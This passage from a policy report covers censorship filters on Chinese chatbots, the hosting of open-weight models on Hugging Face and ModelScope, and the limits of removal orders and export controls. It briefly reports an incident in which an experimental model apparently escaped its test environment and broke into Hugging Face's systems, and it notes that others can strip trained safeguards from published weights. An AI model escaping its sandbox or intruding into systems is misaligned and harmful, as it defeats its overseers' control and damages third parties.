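| Kimi | Moonshot | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

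All five companies are subject to the same national rules, but Baidu's service blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance's, so companies evidently have a lot of discretion in how they comply. A chatbot with a low count may still be evasive, because the researchers counted only cases where the service visibly intervened, not evasive answers that the model had learned to give.

Qwen's filter mainly responded to the question. About three-quarters of its blocks came before the model had written anything, and it blocked the same 33 questions in every round. The other blocks came after the model had answered. To the English question "Who is the leader of China?", the model correctly answered Xi Jinping. The answer reached the researchers' browser, but the page showed a content warning instead.

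Filters that acted on answers were much less consistent. Across the five services, the researchers found 349 questions whose answers a filter had stopped at least once, counting each service and language separately. Filters stopped the answers to only 29 of them in all five rounds. A filter can only cut off an answer that the model has begun to write, so training had not reliably stopped these models from answering questions on subjects their owners wanted to suppress.

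Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source versions of the models lack these filters. DeepSeek is the best example because its website ran DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. Someone running those weights at home could ask any of the 88 questions the website blocked and would get the model's unfiltered response. Qwen is a weaker example because its website ran Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba had not released for download.

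The researchers ran their main tests from outside mainland China. Smaller trials in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed the same pattern, but users on the mainland may face stricter filters. The companies have replaced their models several times since March 2025, so the exact counts are out of date.

The study does not examine trained behaviour beyond a few anecdotes, so it leaves open how much censorship is in the weights themselves. Chinese companies have a reason to train it in. The 2025 standard makes the safety of a model's output one of the main measures of quality during training, and suggests further training on examples that people have labelled for safety. When a company publishes the weights it uses for its Chinese service, users abroad also get the results of that training.

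Researchers could distinguish the effects of training from those of the filter by putting the same 240 questions to a downloaded model and to the company's own chatbot running the same version. Any evasion in the downloaded model would have to come from its training, and anything missing only from the chatbot's answers would point to the filter.

Trained behaviour is also easier to undo than a filter on somebody else's server. Anyone with the weights can train the model to answer questions it used to avoid and upload the result to ModelScope as a derivative model. If many such models stayed on the site for months under accurate descriptions, it would be hard to argue that the state closely controls the catalogue.

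## Whether a second hub makes open weights harder to control

Chinese companies usually publish their weights on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, so an order from Washington or Beijing to one hub would not remove a model from the other. This worries people who fear proliferation, the spread of a capable model to users whom its developer and governments can no longer control. Whether they are right to blame the second hub depends on how much control any hub has over a model after people have downloaded it.

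### The case for open weights

Huang argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training every model from scratch, which spreads leadership in the field among many organisations. Liu Dayiheng, who heads Alibaba's Qwen project, added in Wuzhen that openness reduces the risk of monopoly and helps with specialised uses and less widely spoken languages. Wang reports that Joe Tsai gave the example of a Ugandan nonprofit that used Qwen to develop models covering 68 African languages.

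The savings can be large. Tom's Hardware's July 2026 article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its AI spending, partly by using Chinese models, even though it processed far more text.

Open weights can also help defenders. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras describes an incident in which, by preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so its staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

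Huang sells the chips that run these models, and Tsai and Liu work for a company that sells cloud computing. But many of their customers agree with them. The startup accelerator Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network, and nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products. With a second hub, these companies can switch if the first one fails or changes its terms.

### The case for caution

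A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it or switch the model off, but it can't do either to copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, or see how people use them. It also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model, because others can remove them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that models altered in this way persist through repeated copying, even after the original upload disappears. The study surveyed Hugging Face and GitHub but not ModelScope, so it can't show how much a second hub adds to the problem.

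The worry grows as models improve, and China's commerce ministry shares some of it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, wherever they come from, for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, before and after release. A government could then admit only models that passed, but this would be harder to enforce if people could still easily download a failed model from a foreign hub.

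A second hub could do the most harm in the first hours after a release. If a developer or a government spots a serious danger before many people have copied the files, quick removal might still work. One request might be enough if a single hub dominates, but two hubs in rival countries must both act, and the second may be slow or refuse. The United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026, so they have a way to make such a request.

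### The case that hubs are levers

Some people care less about whether copies survive than about where most developers get their models. Guancha's argument about the "shelf" reflects this concern, as do the US Justice Department's questions about Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

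On this view, most people use whatever their software downloads by default, so a hub's owner, or a government that can give the owner orders, can change what most people use without deleting any copies. China's block on Hugging Face is some evidence for this, since it stopped few determined researchers but made access much harder for beginners. ModelScope then gives Beijing its own way to influence which models people use and weakens Washington's.

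Following a removal order step by step shows what control over a hub can and can't do.

### A US order against Hugging Face

Washington has not issued such an order, but it has come close to related measures. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered several in 2025. One would have added Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access to them without a licence. Another would have allowed US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped these plans, but interest revived in July 2026 when the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that no Entity List action had followed as of October.

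Suppose a Chinese startup publishes a model on both hubs, and the US government later orders Hugging Face to delete it. Hugging Face complies, and programs that fetch the model from there stop working. But the ModelScope copy remains, and an American developer can download the same files by changing a setting, without an account. The order could forbid this too, but the authorities would struggle to detect violations.

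Other copies survive as well. Tom's Hardware points to mirrors and to torrents, which share files directly between users' computers, with no central site to shut down. Companies that have already downloaded the weights can keep running them, even in a data centre with no internet connection.

Derivative models are harder to deal with because Hugging Face would first have to find them, and they don't always list the model they were built from. It would also have to decide which ones count. A company may have trained a Chinese model on so much of its own data that nobody can say how much of the result is still the foreign model. Schnapper-Casteras asks what would happen to a derivative hosted in Europe.

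The order would still have a large effect on businesses. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each, so most customers pay a cloud company to run a model of that size. American cloud companies would probably drop a model that their government had ordered removed from Hugging Face, and most corporate lawyers would advise against using it. Companies could try to run it through foreign subsidiaries, but Tom's Hardware notes that cloud providers' identity checks and US export controls would hinder them.

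Smaller models are much harder to suppress. Yeh [葉] (2026), in *阿里巴巴開源AI模型奪冠 登頂全球開源平台排行榜*, reports that the most-liked model on Hugging Face in December was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, it fits on one of those processors. A removal order would therefore work best on law-abiding companies that use very large models, and worst on someone who already has a small model and intends to commit a crime, which is the case that most concerns people worried about misuse.

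Without ModelScope, the files would still survive on torrents and private disks. ModelScope adds a copy uploaded by the developer, so users don't have to trust a stranger's file. It also gives the developer a place to publish the next version, so the second hub probably matters more for later releases than for a model that is already widely copied.

The US government also has tools that don't depend on any hub. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models by making them disclose their use publicly. An Axios source described the broader pressure, including government purchasing rules and threats of blacklisting, as "slower and more durable" than a ban. These measures target the companies that use a model, so they would work equally well if the files came from ModelScope.

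Such measures would first require finding those companies. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report discusses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The committees warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can run open models on any suitable machine. No hub's records would therefore give a full list of users.

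### A Chinese order against ModelScope

If the Cyberspace Administration of China told Alibaba to remove a Chinese startup's model from ModelScope, Alibaba would almost certainly comply. The repository and any demo would disappear, and software that selects ModelScope for Chinese-language users would fail to find the model.

If ModelScope removed a model at officials' request, beginners in mainland China would lose their easiest source. Hugging Face is probably still blocked there, and smaller Chinese hubs would be unwise to ignore the same request. Researchers with a VPN could still download the files from abroad, and people who already had them could share them with colleagues. But a company running a public chatbot on the model would have trouble keeping it online, because officials can act against the service directly.

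Beijing can't give Hugging Face orders, and it has already blocked the site, which was the most obvious thing it could threaten to do. But it can order the startup to delete the model from its Hugging Face account too. The Chinese government could therefore remove the official copy from both hubs, while a US order to Hugging Face would remove only one. With an American model, Washington would have the advantage, because it could press the developer to delete its own uploads to ModelScope. Control over the official copies therefore depends more on where the developer is based than on where the hubs are based.

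Neither government could easily remove copies that other people had uploaded, and permissive licences have made this harder. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek restricted redistribution of its V3 model in December 2024, but released R1 under the MIT licence, and that Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow anyone to redistribute the files. A company that has granted that right has little legal basis for asking Hugging Face to take down someone else's copy. Foreign users might notice the Chinese order only when the next version failed to appear.

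A real removal would be better evidence than either of these examples. Researchers could prepare for one by recording digital fingerprints (short codes that are the same only for identical files) of the major models on both hubs. After a removal, they could count the surviving copies and check how many cloud companies still offered the model. If commercial use collapsed while hundreds of copies remained, the view that controlling a hub limits a model's use would be largely right. If use hardly changed, control over the hub would have mattered little. The count would miss derivatives, since any change to a file changes its fingerprint.

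### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion, including $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to keep its staff, according to Fang [方] (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. By the end of October the Justice Department had neither challenged the deal nor made a "second request", the formal demand for information that begins a deeper review. The review was still open on 5 December, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

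ModelScope would give developers an alternative if Nvidia broke Huang's promise to keep Hugging Face open, even though Alibaba is not a neutral owner either. Alibaba also sells computing and competes with many of the companies that publish on ModelScope.

The purchase could also make Hugging Face easier for governments to influence. Nvidia needs US licences to sell some of its chips abroad, so it would have more to lose than an independent Hugging Face by refusing an informal request from Washington. Alibaba is in a similar position with Beijing. But Nvidia profits when people run open models, which gives it a reason to resist removing them. There is no public evidence yet of how it would respond.

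### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to giving foreigners access to them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Rong [荣] (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable.

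These conditions cover the strongest Chinese models, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The table shows how Rong applies the draft to four models.

| Model | Condition it meets | Open weights? | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | over 2 trillion parameters | yes | open version largely unaffected |
| Qwen3.8-Max | over 2 trillion parameters | yes | open version largely unaffected |
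| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | top ten for capability | yes | largely unaffected |
| ERNIE 5.0 | over 2 trillion parameters | no | exemption does not apply |

The exemption reflects the fact that the state can't recall published weights, but it doesn't settle how unreleased models will be treated. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases will need approval. Exporters must already register certain transfers while the ministry works on the final rules. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

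Registration lets Beijing intervene before the files reach any hub, when it can still stop them. So far it doesn't seem to have stopped many releases. In the first week of November, Moonshot and Baidu released weights and Tencent announced it would do the same. It is also unclear whether uploading a model only to ModelScope would count as an export, since foreigners can download from it freely.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Reuters had reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba and other companies about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, so the final rules could be stricter on future releases than the draft.

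### US chip rules

American chip controls act even earlier, by limiting what Chinese companies can train. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the computing power behind the most advanced models, and it added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adapted. DeepSeek, for example, built V3 and R1 with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules.

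Chip controls could keep some models off hubs by making them unaffordable to train, but they may also make Chinese developers keener on open models. Jin and colleagues studied how often developers forked language-model projects on GitHub, which means making their own copies to work on. Around major US policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 forks per project among Chinese developers, or about one extra fork for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 per project among American developers.

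The difference was largest around export controls on computing power. When access to foreign technology looks uncertain, a model that people can run on their own machines becomes more attractive. The study found an association that could have other causes, but it gives some reason to expect that chip controls will lead to fewer Chinese models and a stronger desire to share them.

### Developers' choices before release

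Before any hub is involved, a developer decides what goes into a model and whether to publish it. Baidu's chief executive was once among China's strongest advocates of closed models, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, but in June 2025 the company released its ERNIE 4.5 models openly. It withheld the weights of ERNIE 5.0 but published those of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026.

Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same week. Wang's account of the release doesn't name a hub, but Moonshot has used both hubs for earlier models, so K3.1 Pro is probably on both. Every unaltered copy has the abilities and safeguards Moonshot gave it, whichever hub it came from, and neither hub can change them now.

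Baidu can still correct, restrict or withdraw ERNIE 5.0 because it kept the model closed, but it can no longer do so with the copies of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base that people have downloaded.
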